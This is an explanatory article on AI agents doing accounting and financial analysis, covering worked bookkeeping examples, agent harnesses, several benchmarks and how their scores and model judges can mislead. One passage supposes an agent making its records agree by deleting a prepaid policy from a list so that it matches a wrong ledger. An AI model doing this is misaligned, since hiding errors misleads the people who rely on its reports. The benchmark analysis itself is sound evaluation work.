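# How reliable AI agents are at finance and accounting work

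## Finance and accounting tasks and the agents that attempt them

AI agents for finance and accounting are language models that work in a loop, opening files, running calculations and writing entries or spreadsheets until they deliver an answer. Researchers now test them on the ordinary work of bookkeepers, accountants and financial analysts, such as recording transactions, closing the books each month, researching companies, building forecasts and valuing businesses. Most of this work consists of small steps under known rules, but it is difficult because a wrong figure can look exactly like a right one, and accounting software will usually accept both.

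### A $1,200 insurance bill

On 1 December a company pays a $1,200 bill for a year's insurance starting that day. The bookkeeper records the payment as a journal entry, which is a set of equal debits and credits to named accounts. A debit increases an asset or an expense and a credit reduces it; the reverse is true for liabilities, equity and income. This entry debits Prepaid Insurance $1,200 and credits Cash $1,200. The company has no expense yet, because it has exchanged cash for another asset, a year of unused insurance cover.

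By 31 December, one month of cover has expired, so a second entry debits Insurance Expense $100 and credits Prepaid Insurance $100, leaving $1,100 in the prepaid account. The bookkeeper repeats that entry every month until the balance reaches zero the following November. A free textbook chapter, OpenStax's *Discuss the Adjustment Process and Illustrate Common Types of Adjusting Entries*, works through the same pattern with a six-month policy.

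Now suppose the bookkeeper charges the whole bill to Insurance Expense in December.

| Month-end | Correct expense | Correct prepaid balance | Expense if charged at once | Prepaid balance if charged at once | Error in the month's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | $100 | $1,100 | $1,200 | $0 | $1,100 too low |
| January | $100 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $100 too high |
| February | $100 | $900 | $0 | $0 | $100 too high |
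| November | $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100 too high |

December's reported profit is too low, and the profit for each of the next eleven months is slightly too high. If the company's financial year ends in December, the error moves $1,100 of profit from one year into the next. By the end of November the balances are right again, although nobody has corrected anything. This is a silent error, meaning a wrong result that looks plausible and produces no error message.

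The general ledger, the complete record of the company's journal entries by account, doesn't reveal the mistake either, because debits equal credits throughout. The mistake also doesn't show on the balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes on a given date. *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that assets equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity. On 31 December the mistaken entry leaves assets $1,100 too low. Ignoring tax, equity is also $1,100 too low, because the mistake reduces profit. The two sides still match, so a balance sheet that balances is only weak evidence that its figures are right.

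Someone also has to remember to record the $100 insurance expense each month, because no invoice arrives to prompt the entry. Companies make such adjustments during the month-end close, when accountants post the last transactions, list the balance of every account, reconcile and adjust those balances, and then prepare the statements. The insurance adjustment is a deferral, because the company paid before the cost counted as an expense. An accrual covers the opposite case, in which the cost belongs in the accounts before cash moves. If the electricity supplier will not bill for December until mid-January, the accountant estimates the cost, debits an expense and credits a liability in December. OpenStax describes the analysis behind journal entries as the only analytical part of the accounting cycle, and the rest as methodical posting and summarising. That is a simplification, since reconciliation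 also takes judgement, but the insurance mistake did occur in the analysis behind a journal entry.

Reconciliation means comparing two records that should agree and explaining or correcting every difference. It catches the insurance error only if the second record is compiled independently of the ledger. An accountant who lists the unexpired policies from the policy documents will find $1,100 of cover against a ledger balance of zero. If the list comes from the ledger instead, both records show zero and the reconciliation passes.

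### Forecasts and valuations

Financial analysts use the same statements to look forward, usually by building a financial model, a workbook whose formulas calculate forecasts or a valuation from stated assumptions. A three-statement model links the income statement, the balance sheet and the cash flow statement. Noble Desktop's *How Three Financial Statements are Linked* explains that net income goes into retained earnings on the balance sheet and to the top of the cash flow statement. Wall Street Prep, a training company, gives the first link as a formula: retained earnings equal the opening balance plus net income minus dividends. The second link needs adjustments because profit and cash differ. In the insurance example, December's profit reflects only $100 of cost although the company paid $1,200, so the cash flow statement starts from net income and subtracts the $1,100 rise in prepaid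 insurance. The closing cash figure then goes on the balance sheet. When the analyst changes an assumption, such as sales growth, formulas carry the change through all three statements. If someone types a number over one of those formulas, the model may look correct until the assumption behind it changes and part of the model fails to update.

A discounted cash flow valuation estimates what a business is worth today from the cash it should generate later. The analyst forecasts a cash flow (CF) for each of n years, adds a terminal value (TV) for everything after that, and discounts each amount at a rate r that reflects its risk:

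value = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + … + (CFₙ + TV)/(1 + r)ⁿ

Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University's Stern School of Business, shows in his lecture notes how much a valuation depends on choosing the right r. His example company is expected to pay its shareholders between $50 and $83.49 a year for five years, with a terminal value of $1,603. Discounted at 13.625%, the return that shareholders require, their stake is worth $1,073, about four-fifths of which comes from the terminal value. Using 9.94%, the blended cost of the company's debt and equity, raises the result to $1,248. The opposite error is to discount the combined cash flows to lenders and shareholders at the shareholders' rate, which gives $813 after subtracting the debt. The formulas compute correctly in all three versions, so finding the errors requires knowing which rate belongs with which cash flow.

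### How an agent works through a task

An agent runs a language model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and agents for accounting follow the same pattern. The user's request goes to the model together with instructions and a list of tools. The model's output is either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to open a file. Software around the model carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again, until the model produces a message with no tool call. That message is usually an answer, but it can also be a question to the user.

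*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of test tasks from the companies Mercor and Ramp, includes extracts from one such run. The task concerned a fictional law firm that pays some costs on its clients' behalf and expects to recover them. These costs are an asset until the client repays them. The agent had to reconcile the firm's list of these advances with the general ledger and check that the firm had recorded the recoverable costs as assets and the others as expenses. The request did not name any files.

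The agent, built on the model Muse-Spark-1.1, first listed the available files. It read five sheets of the workbook that tracks the advances, then the trial balance, a settlement summary and a folder of invoices from contract attorneys. It filtered the ledger for one client's case number and later ran a short program to scan supplier bills on other cases. After 19 turns and 41 tool calls, it answered that the list of advances and the ledger account agreed at $0.00, and that the only correction needed was a new label on three transactions worth $2,950.

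The firm had in fact charged $23,500 of contract attorney fees to expenses when they belonged in the asset account, the same mistake as in the insurance example but with a larger amount. The agent had retrieved the relevant bills but never opened the addendum that made the fees recoverable. It then concluded from the zero balance that nothing needed moving, although wrongly expensing the fees would also have left the balance at zero. The answer met 11 of the graders' 24 requirements.

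That task asked only for a written answer. Many others also require the agent to post an entry or build a schedule, and that work matters more than its final message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the record of a run from its outcome. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The equivalent test in bookkeeping is whether the accrual is in the ledger with the right amount and date.

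The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, assembles the prompt, sets limits and applies the stopping rule. Benchek and colleagues gave their agents 91 tools for files, PDFs, spreadsheets, mail, code and accounting software. They capped each attempt at 500 steps and 5 million tokens, the word fragments a model processes, and the harness reported at each step how much remained. A second harness, modelled on Ramp's own, blocks exact repeats of earlier tool calls. It lets agents read several files in parallel but makes them write one change at a time so that edits cannot collide.

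The harness also manages memory. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and every tool result makes the prompt longer. Bolin explains that when a Codex session grows too long, the software replaces its history with a shorter version. In a long close, a figure that the agent read early on may therefore be condensed or dropped. For these reasons, Anthropic treats a test of an agent as a test of the harness and the model together.

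An agent works in steps, so it can inspect material and revise its work along the way, which a model that answers in one go cannot do. Inspection is reading files, formulas and intermediate results before and during a change. For the insurance bill, that means opening the policy to find its start date before posting anything. State revision is changing entries, cells or reported figures already produced, in response to new evidence or a check. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example of state revision. A model reads a bundle of invoices, bank statements and contracts, writes journal entries and reports a balance sheet. A fixed program then recalculates the balance sheet from those entries and returns any differences, such as reported current assets of $48,500 where the entries give $51,300. The model gets one turn to revise. The program identifies mismatches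 between the entries and the balance sheet but doesn't give the correct figures, so a revision can make the two agree while both remain wrong.

Error recovery takes more than revising work. The agent has to notice a mistake made during the task, repair it and still deliver correct work. Suppose an agent expenses the whole $1,200 cost of an insurance policy, then finds while listing the company's prepaid costs that the policy has eleven months left. It recovers if it reverses the entry and posts the correct one. Deleting the policy from the list to match the ledger would also be a revision, but it would make the error harder to find.

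### Why passing the exams is not enough

Language models could pass the accounting profession's exams by 2023. That year GPT-4, given ten worked examples in the prompt, averaged 85.1% across certification exams for public accountants, management accountants, internal auditors and US tax agents. The questions were multiple choice, and the model could use a calculator and search the web. According to Bloomberg Government's *CFA, CPA Exams Prove Valuable Skills*, newer models comfortably pass simulated public-accountant exams and pass all three parts of the chartered financial analyst exam in minutes.

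An exam question supplies the facts needed to answer it. It might say that a company paid $1,200 on 1 December for a year's insurance and ask for the prepaid balance on 31 December, and any model that passes will answer $1,100. In a company, the accountant has to notice the bill without being asked, look up its dates, find out how the company treats small prepayments and check that a colleague has not already posted it. The tasks of Benchek and colleagues are closer to this work. A task needs 7.5 files on average, the request usually doesn't name them, and the designers planted contradictions among the documents. Mistakes also last longer in company accounts than in an exam, because a wrong December entry for this policy distorts the next eleven months.

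*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) gave company valuation tasks to 55 people, who had the same input files as AI agents and no network access, but not the agents' time limit. Senior analysts scored 88.3, junior analysts 69.9 and finance students 53.1. The juniors were close to the seniors on the mechanics of the work (85.8 against 92.5) but far behind on judgement (59.1 against 88.9). This evidence is indirect, because it compares levels of experience rather than exam marks, and only 12 of the participants were senior. It suggests that much of the difference between a good analyst and a beginner lies in judgement, which is harder to examine than mechanics.

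### What reliable professional use requires

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical engineering: consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm that failures cause. It treats all four as independent of capability, so a more capable model is not necessarily more reliable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on their surroundings, as an agent with access to a ledger does.

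Accounting and finance work first requires figures that are correct in each period as well as in total. The insurance bill comes to $1,200 over the year in both versions of the books, but one version is wrong in every month. Figures must also be traceable, so that another person can follow them from the statement to the entry and then to the invoice or contract. Without that link, a reviewer can confirm a number only by redoing the work. Tumpati and colleagues include traceability in their strictest measure, which accepts an entry only if its accounts, amount and cited documents are all correct.

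Agents also have to do the work equally well every time. A company closes its books twelve times a year, and if an agent has a 95% chance of a clean close each month, independently of the other months, the chance of a clean year is about 54%. Average error rates can also mislead because failures vary so much in severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* observes that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, but an average counts a mislabelled $40 taxi fare and a payment to the wrong supplier as one error each.

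Finally, an agent has to know when to stop and ask. The loop allows this because the final message can be a question, but most of the tests don't. Benchek and colleagues left out every task that needs a person's input, and they acknowledge that this removes a skill staff accountants use constantly. Tumpati and colleagues test a narrower version of this skill. Some of their document bundles contain contradictions, and the correct response is to flag the contradiction and leave the balance sheet blank. If the insurer's bill shows $1,200 and the signed policy shows $1,020, no calculation will settle which amount the company owes, so someone has to call the insurer.

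## How the benchmarks are built and scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring what an agent delivers. A score of 50% can mean that an agent did half of every task or that it completed half the tasks in full. The tasks may be an ordinary month's work or the hardest that the designers could find.

### Where the tasks come from

The most realistic tasks use a real company's files. AccountingBench, which the company Penrose published in 2025, does this for the month-end close. According to Benchek and colleagues, it tests closing the books of one real software company and compares the results with a human accountant's work. Real files contain whatever gaps and odd habits the staff left in them, so the benchmark's designers don't have to invent any. But other companies keep their books differently, and the accountant's work may contain mistakes.

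Companies also rarely let outsiders publish their accounts. For example, the first version of MBABench, a benchmark of financial spreadsheet work, had 202 tasks, but its makers released only 38, citing intellectual-property restrictions (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*).

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that professionals built from their own work, rather than the original work files. These professionals had an average of 14 years' experience. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the finished product. The benchmark leaves out tasks that need proprietary software, personal data or conversations with other people, which excludes much of an accountant's daily work.

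In other benchmarks, practitioners invent the company as well. For APEX-Accounting, 42 accounting experts designed fictional businesses, each frozen at a month-end, and recorded every contradiction they planted in the files, so they know what a correct answer should mention. To check the answers, Benchek and colleagues gave 20 tasks to experts who had never seen them. These experts disagreed with the official answer on one task, and on 3 of the 276 criteria overall. That is reassuring, but with only 20 tasks checked, the true share of faulty tasks could be as high as a quarter. The planted contradictions are also limited to those the designers thought of.

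Poeltl and colleagues released MBABench-2.0 in October 2026. Finance experts wrote 101 tasks for it, each requiring an agent to build a workbook from scratch. The longest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. The tasks use no client data, so the team could publish everything.

A program can also produce the records. FinMaster, which Benchek and colleagues cite as an example, uses a simulator to generate text-only accounting tasks. SpreadsheetBench 2 starts from finished workbooks and removes parts or inserts errors, so the original serves as the answer. This method is exact and cheap, and benchmark makers can produce new tasks after each new AI model is released. But as Poeltl and colleagues point out, a workbook with parts removed already has its structure. Deciding on that structure is a large part of a modeller's job.

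Any of these tasks can leak into a model's training data. Mercor keeps the scored APEX-Accounting tasks private for this reason and publishes only samples from one additional fictional company, according to its public leaderboard, *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. Outsiders therefore can't inspect the scored tasks. MBABench-2.0's tasks and solutions are public, so anyone can check them or train a model on them. OpenAI published 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks.

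### Cells, criteria and ledgers

The simplest scoring method, which SpreadsheetBench 2 mostly uses, is a program that checks whether the cell values in the agent's workbook match the reference. The check is instant and repeatable. But because it compares only values, it can't distinguish a working formula from a number that the agent typed in.

In MBABench-2.0, the agent answers a fixed set of questions on one sheet of its workbook, and a program compares the answers with the correct ones. One task has 130 questions. The program ignores differences in rounding or date format, and it ignores the sign of costs. It rejects figures given in thousands when they should be in millions, and any figure the agent typed in instead of calculating. If any answer is wrong, the whole task fails the accuracy test.

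Much of the quality of accounting work can't be judged from a single spreadsheet cell, so most of the newer benchmarks use rubric criteria, which are yes-or-no requirements. APEX-Accounting tasks have an average of 13.7 criteria, all weighted equally. One criterion for the law-firm task requires the answer to state that the contract attorney fees total $23,500. The mean criteria score is the average share of criteria met, so it gives credit for partly correct work. That credit can be generous, as with the law-firm answer, which earned 46% despite missing the main error.

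MBABench-2.0 has 129 criteria, of which 105 to 126 apply to any one task. They include whether formulas contain typed-in numbers and whether the whole timeline is calculated from one labelled date. To show that flaws in a spreadsheet's design can be expensive, Poeltl and colleagues cite Barclays' 2008 purchase of Lehman Brothers assets, in which an unclear spreadsheet led the bank to buy 179 more assets than it intended. Accuracy carries only 19% of the weight in the benchmark's score, and an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would score around 50%, so the pass rate is more informative. To pass, every answer in a workbook must be correct, and the workbook can fail only a few of the other criteria, with a separate limit for each of four levels of importance.

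A fourth rule checks the final state of the system, such as the entries in the ledger. FinBalance applies a version of this rule to the model's journal entries. APEX-Accounting doesn't check the final state, although 26 of its original 160 tasks involved entering or updating transactions. Each of its tasks ends in a written message, and the judge is given only the request, the criterion and that message, so the scoring wouldn't catch an agent that described an entry correctly but posted it twice.

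### Experts' preferences and GDPval

Experts score GDPval without an answer key. An expert from the relevant occupation sees the request and files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. A comparison takes over an hour. For the main results, each model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three graders judged every attempt.

This method suits work such as a client memo, where several quite different versions could be good. It is poor at catching wrong numbers, because a grader may prefer the better-looking document. Two human experts agreed 71% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader that agreed with humans 66% of the time. The blinding was also imperfect, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. When other experts reviewed the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's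 version in 23% of their ratings. They called its work bad or catastrophic in about 29%, including roughly 3% where they chose catastrophic.

The 44 occupations listed in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) include accountants and auditors, financial managers, financial and investment analysts, personal financial advisers, and securities sales agents. Each of these five has five public tasks, so all the public evidence on them comes from 25 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) found that win rates varied widely between occupations, with some models near parity in some occupations and all models weak in others.

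OpenAI's later announcements give each model one figure covering all 44 occupations. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures count ties as successes, but Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also reports a stricter rate that counts only wins, so the two are easy to confuse. The April announcement also gives GPT-5.5 a score of 88.5% on investment-banking modelling tasks, but those tasks are internal to OpenAI.

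Since then the measure has changed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, reports results on GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation by the testing company Artificial Analysis that uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that ranks competitors by who beats whom. Claude Fable 5 had 1,760 points and GPT-5.6 Sol 1,748, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 52% of the time. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which corresponds to losing roughly 56% of comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* do not include GDPval. None of these later figures measures how often a model matched a human accountant or analyst.

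Even a high win rate doesn't translate directly into time saved. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time for a task when an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the work if it falls short:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

The expected time per task is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's time, R the review time, w the model's win rate and H the time the expert would need alone. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% and was about 90 times faster than the expert, so M is under five minutes. The expected time is therefore about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times faster than the expert working alone. The calculation assumes that the reviewer always recognises inadequate work, and the paper acknowledges that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

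### One success in several attempts, or success every time

Agents give different answers when they repeat a task, and two similar-looking measures describe this in very different ways. Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. If someone picks k of those attempts at random, pass@k is the chance that at least one of them succeeded, and pass^k is the chance that all of them did:

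pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a.

If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts and k is four, there are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four attempts. Only two attempts failed, so every choice of four includes a success and pass@4 is 100%. Of the 70 choices, C(6, 4) = 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. Raising the 75% success rate to the fourth power would give 32%, but that method overstates consistency on average when there are only a few attempts.

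| Successes in 8 attempts | Success rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 79% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 99% | 1% |
| 6 | 75% | 100% | 21% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 100% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A benchmark averages these values over its tasks. The choice of measure can change the score a lot. In July 2026, the best pass@8 on APEX-Accounting was 21.5%, while the best pass^8 was 2.6%. Pass@k is relevant when the successful attempt is easy to identify, for example by running tests on computer code. A company closing its books has no answer key for choosing among eight versions, so pass^k is more relevant to it. MBABench-2.0 records only one attempt per task, so it can't measure consistency.

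Pass^k can't be calculated from an average success rate either. An agent that always solves the same three-quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^4 of 75%, while an agent with a 75% chance of solving each task has a pass^4 of about 32%. The first agent is far easier to use because a manager can learn which tasks not to give it.

There is a similar gap between meeting most criteria and meeting all of them. If a task has ten independent criteria and an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With 24 criteria, as in the law-firm task, the figure falls to 29%. Real criteria are not independent, since one wrong assumption can make an agent fail five of them at once. Failures are therefore concentrated in fewer tasks, and the share of perfect answers is higher than this calculation suggests.

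### Checking the model judges

Having experts grade thousands of answers is too slow and expensive, so most rubric benchmarks use a language model, called a model judge, to check whether each answer meets each criterion. Researchers validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human graders' verdicts.

For APEX-Accounting, Benchek and colleagues took 120 answers from three models, which had 1,687 grading criteria in total. Three experts marked every criterion, and the team compared ten judges against their majority vote. They chose DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which agreed with the majority on 97.1% of the criteria. The experts were unanimous on 89.2% of the criteria and one was outvoted on the rest, so the average expert agreed with the majority about 96.4% of the time, roughly as often as the judge did.

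The judge's mistakes still add up over a whole task. It wrongly rejected 21 of the 820 criteria that the experts considered met, or 2.6%. If such mistakes were independent, a perfect answer to a task with 13.7 criteria would get full marks about 70% of the time, and eight perfect answers in a row would all get full marks about 6% of the time. The mistakes probably concentrate on a few awkward criteria, so the effect should be smaller. But judge error affects pass^8 more than it affects the mean criteria score, and it may partly explain why pass^8 is so low.

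Benchek and colleagues argue that the remaining errors are small and affect all models equally, so they should hardly change the ranking, but their own breakdown only partly supports this. The judge agreed with the experts 98.0% of the time on answers from Claude Fable 5 and 94.7% of the time on those from GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the criteria that the judge credited to GPT-5.6 Sol, the experts considered about 8% unmet. Errors of this size won't move a model from last place to first, but they could change the order of models that are next to each other in the ranking.

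Poeltl and colleagues first tested their judge, which runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, on made-up examples. For each of the 109 criteria the judge handles, they prepared one workbook that clearly met the criterion and one that deliberately violated it. The judge was right 98.2% of the time and missed 3.4% of the violations. They then tested it on 12 real attempts by agents, which experts also graded. Its accuracy was 96.4%, but it missed 11.1% of the violations. Accuracy stayed high despite these misses because only about a fifth of the verdicts concerned a real violation, so a judge that approved everything would have been about 81% accurate.

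The judge also flagged 1.82% of satisfied criteria as violations. At that rate, a perfect workbook checked against 109 criteria would have no false violations only about 14% of the time. This is one reason the pass rule tolerates a few violations. The team calculates that a perfect workbook passes 94.6% of the time with that tolerance. The tolerance and the violations the judge misses both let some flawed workbooks pass, so the team describes its pass rate as an upper bound on the share of acceptable work. The best agent's 16% pass rate in October 2026 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

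A judge might also favour answers from its own model family. To test this, Poeltl and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Fable 5.1, regrade 303 attempts. Its scores were about 1.9 points lower on average, but the gap between the GPT-based and Claude-based agents barely changed, from 11.3 to 11.6 points. Benchek and colleagues had DeepSeek-v4-Flash attempt their benchmark and grade its own answers. It scored 37.1%, level with the seventh of nine models, which rules out a large bias but not one of a few points.

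None of these checks shows that the criteria are the right ones. A rubric may mark down a defensible answer where professionals reasonably differ, so *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* grades against the practice of several analysts.

### What can make the scores misleading

APEX-Accounting is hard partly because its makers removed the easier work. Leading models scored too well on the original 599 candidate tasks for a useful comparison, so the makers ran Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on them and kept the fictional companies on which the three did worst. The scores therefore reflect the hard end of the pool, and an agent would probably do better on an ordinary month's work. The selection could also put those three models and their relatives at a disadvantage. Benchek and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say that using three models reduces the effect on any one of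 them, and that the successors of two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came first and third. This is a fair defence of the ranking, but it doesn't address how the selection affected the level of the scores.

Most of the benchmarks also lack a human baseline. GDPval has one because it always compares a model's work with a professional's. Poeltl and colleagues deliberately report none for MBABench-2.0. They argue that a professional standard depends on what the work requires, not on how many people meet it. They also argue that a human pass rate would vary with the modellers' experience, the time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work. They add that the standard is attainable because a model solution, "modified where necessary", satisfies each criterion. But it is easier to meet each criterion in some adjusted workbook than to meet nearly all of them in the same one. Without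 a human baseline, nobody can tell whether experienced modellers working to a deadline would pass 90% of these tasks or 40%.

To check the tasks in APEX-Accounting, new experts re-solved 20 of them and matched the official answer on 19. This is the closest thing the benchmark has to a human baseline, although the paper presents it as a test of the tasks and not as a human score. It suggests that a competent accountant with enough time could readily solve the tasks.

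The ban on clarifying questions also affects the scores. Benchek and colleagues left out the tasks that called for a question or a refusal, explaining that there were only 24 and that they would have needed a person to reply. GDPval allows a single attempt, with no questions and no second draft. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse, though in an office it could have asked for those details. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra asks targeted questions when the answer could change the result, but a benchmark without a person to reply can't measure whether it asks the right ones.

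Benchmarks can also change while keeping the same name. The July 2026 paper on APEX-Accounting used 160 tasks, averaged three runs per task and reported a top score of 56.4%. Mercor's leaderboard now uses 100 tasks, averages four runs, penalises answers that hedge across several possibilities, and shows a top score of 71.5%. Newer models surely explain part of the difference, but the test changed too, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure progress.

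Finally, the organisations that build and fund these tests have a commercial interest in the results. Mercor licenses training data and advertises more than 50,000 tasks on its leaderboard page. Mercor and Ramp, which has its own accounting agent, conclude in their paper that progress will come mainly from better models, including through accounting-specific training. That may well be true, but it also favours Mercor's business. The leaderboard page describes the test companies as "real businesses" in one place and as simulated in another; according to the paper, they are synthetic. To their credit, Mercor and Ramp published their test software along with the sample tasks, and reported that a harness modelled on Ramp's own raised scores by only 1.2 points on average.

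OpenAI designed GDPval and uses it to promote its models, although a competitor's model ranked first in the initial results. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported MBABench-2.0, on which their models lead. Regrading with a Claude judge addresses the worry that an OpenAI judge favours OpenAI's agents, but it can't show whether the funding influenced the choice of tasks. All 101 tasks and their solutions are public, so an accountant can check them.

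## Researching companies and filings

Financial analysts answer many questions using documents that companies have to publish. In the United States, public companies file annual reports (10-Ks) and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which puts them in a free database called EDGAR. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) cites an estimate that junior finance staff sometimes spend up to 40% of their week gathering data. The benchmark, run by the testing company Vals AI, measures how well agents can do this work.

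### From a filing to a conclusion

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) describes how a finance expert answered a question about the percentage change in the number of shares Netflix bought back between the fourth quarters of 2023 and 2024. The expert found Netflix's annual reports for both years on EDGAR, added up the October to December purchases from the table in each, and calculated the change. An agent using the same reports found that purchases fell 78.72%, from 5,477,608 shares to 1,165,827. The expert's answer was 79%.

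The agent then added, without being asked, that much higher share prices were largely responsible for the fall. But the figures in its own answer show that Netflix bought fewer shares mainly because it spent less. Multiplying the shares bought each month by their average price gives purchases of about $2.5 billion in late 2023 and $911 million in late 2024. At a constant price, that cut in spending would have reduced the number of shares bought by 64%. The rise in the average price, from about $456 to $781, would have reduced it by only 42% if spending had stayed the same. The answer still got full marks because the expert's answer covered only the numbers.

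### The right number from the wrong year

An answer can also be wrong even when every figure in it is correct. Suppose an analyst wants to compare a retailer's sales growth in 2024 with that of a competitor whose financial year is the calendar year. The retailer names each financial year after the January in which it ends, so its financial year 2024 ran from 1 February 2023 to 31 January 2024.

| Retailer's name for the year | Months covered | Sales | Growth |
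|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | February 2022 to January 2023 | $800 million | |
| Fiscal 2024 | February 2023 to January 2024 | $1,000 million | 25% |
| Fiscal 2025 | February 2024 to January 2025 | $1,050 million | 5% |

Eleven months of calendar 2024 fall in the retailer's fiscal 2025, so the growth rate to compare is that year's 5%. An agent that looks for "fiscal 2024" will report 25%. Its sales figures match the filing, its arithmetic is correct and its citation leads to a page with both figures, but the growth rate is for the wrong year. If the competitor grew by 10%, the analyst will wrongly conclude that the retailer is growing faster.

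Companies name their fiscal years differently. Walmart calls the year that ended on 31 January 2025 fiscal 2025, while Target calls the year that ended one day later fiscal 2024. This seems to have confused even the benchmark's designers. One sample question, which Vals AI classes as easy, asks for Salesforce's revenue in the quarter ended 31 December 2024, but Salesforce's quarters end in January, April, July and October. An agent has to notice this and work out which quarter is meant.

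Definitions can cause the same problem. A sample question in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay a rebate to policyholders in 2025 or 2020. US rules require health insurers to spend at least 80% or 85% of their premiums on medical costs, depending on the type of plan, and to pay rebates if they spend less. Centene's medical costs in 2020 were 86.2% of its premium revenue, just above the higher minimum. Dividing the same costs by combined premium and service revenue gives 83.1%, which would suggest that Centene owed a rebate.

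The agent chose the right denominator, answered no for both years and passed every check. But it added in a note that the rule applies to individual plans, not to the company as a whole, and that Centene had recorded liabilities under the rule, $238 million at the end of 2020 and $294 million at the end of 2025. Some policyholders could therefore reasonably say the answer was yes. Vals AI aims for questions with a single unambiguous answer, but these are hard to write even about one ratio.

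### Easy and hard research questions

The original benchmark had 537 questions, which finance professionals wrote and reviewed. Bigeard and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 46.8% correctly, averaged across nine types of question. Each question took o3 about three minutes and cost $3.79, compared with 17 minutes and $25.66 for an expert. They didn't report how often a second expert, working alone, would have reached the right answer, so the benchmark has no human accuracy score to compare with the model's.

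Version 2 has 927 questions. Vals AI keeps 450 of them private and uses those for the published scores. Agents have two hours per question and six tools, which search EDGAR, search the web, download pages, look things up in those pages, calculate, and fetch share prices. Three model judges grade each answer against the question's list of weighted checks. Some checks are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers that a satisfactory answer must contain. An answer that misses any dealbreaker scores zero, and other answers get credit for the checks they pass. Vals AI runs each model three times and reports the average, which doesn't measure consistency between runs.

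The table gives the best score that any model achieved on each type of question in version 2, as of 29 October 2026.

| Type of question | Example | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | Compare a quarter's results with the company's earlier forecasts | 84.8% |
| General qualitative | Compare three retailers' priorities for investment, dividends and debt | 83.4% |
| General quantitative | Compare how long two retailers hold their inventory | 81.8% |
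| Market analysis | Measure how a share price reacted to the sale of a business | 79.7% |
| Disclosure analysis | Track changes in how a company reports its divisions | 74.5% |
| Adjustments | Reconcile official operating income with the profit of each division | 60.5% |
| Comparables | Rank banks by how far their capital exceeds the legal minimum | 52.0% |
| Precedents | Rank recent acquisitions by price relative to earnings | 49.8% |
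| Financial modelling | Judge whether one company could justify buying another | 34.5% |

Agents do well when they have to find, summarise or compare information that is mostly in the filings. They do much worse when they first have to put figures from several companies on the same basis. For example, an analyst comparing two acquisitions may need to add exploration costs back to one company's earnings because the other company treats them differently. Missing one adjustment changes the final ratio, and if the grading counts that ratio as a dealbreaker, the whole answer scores zero.

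The same rule makes it hard to earn credit for long calculations. On a question that required a discounted cash flow valuation, the small model GPT 5.4 Nano took 34 turns, and its figures were close to the expected ones but not close enough to pass most of the checks. Claude Opus 4.7 passed most of the checks in 12 turns.

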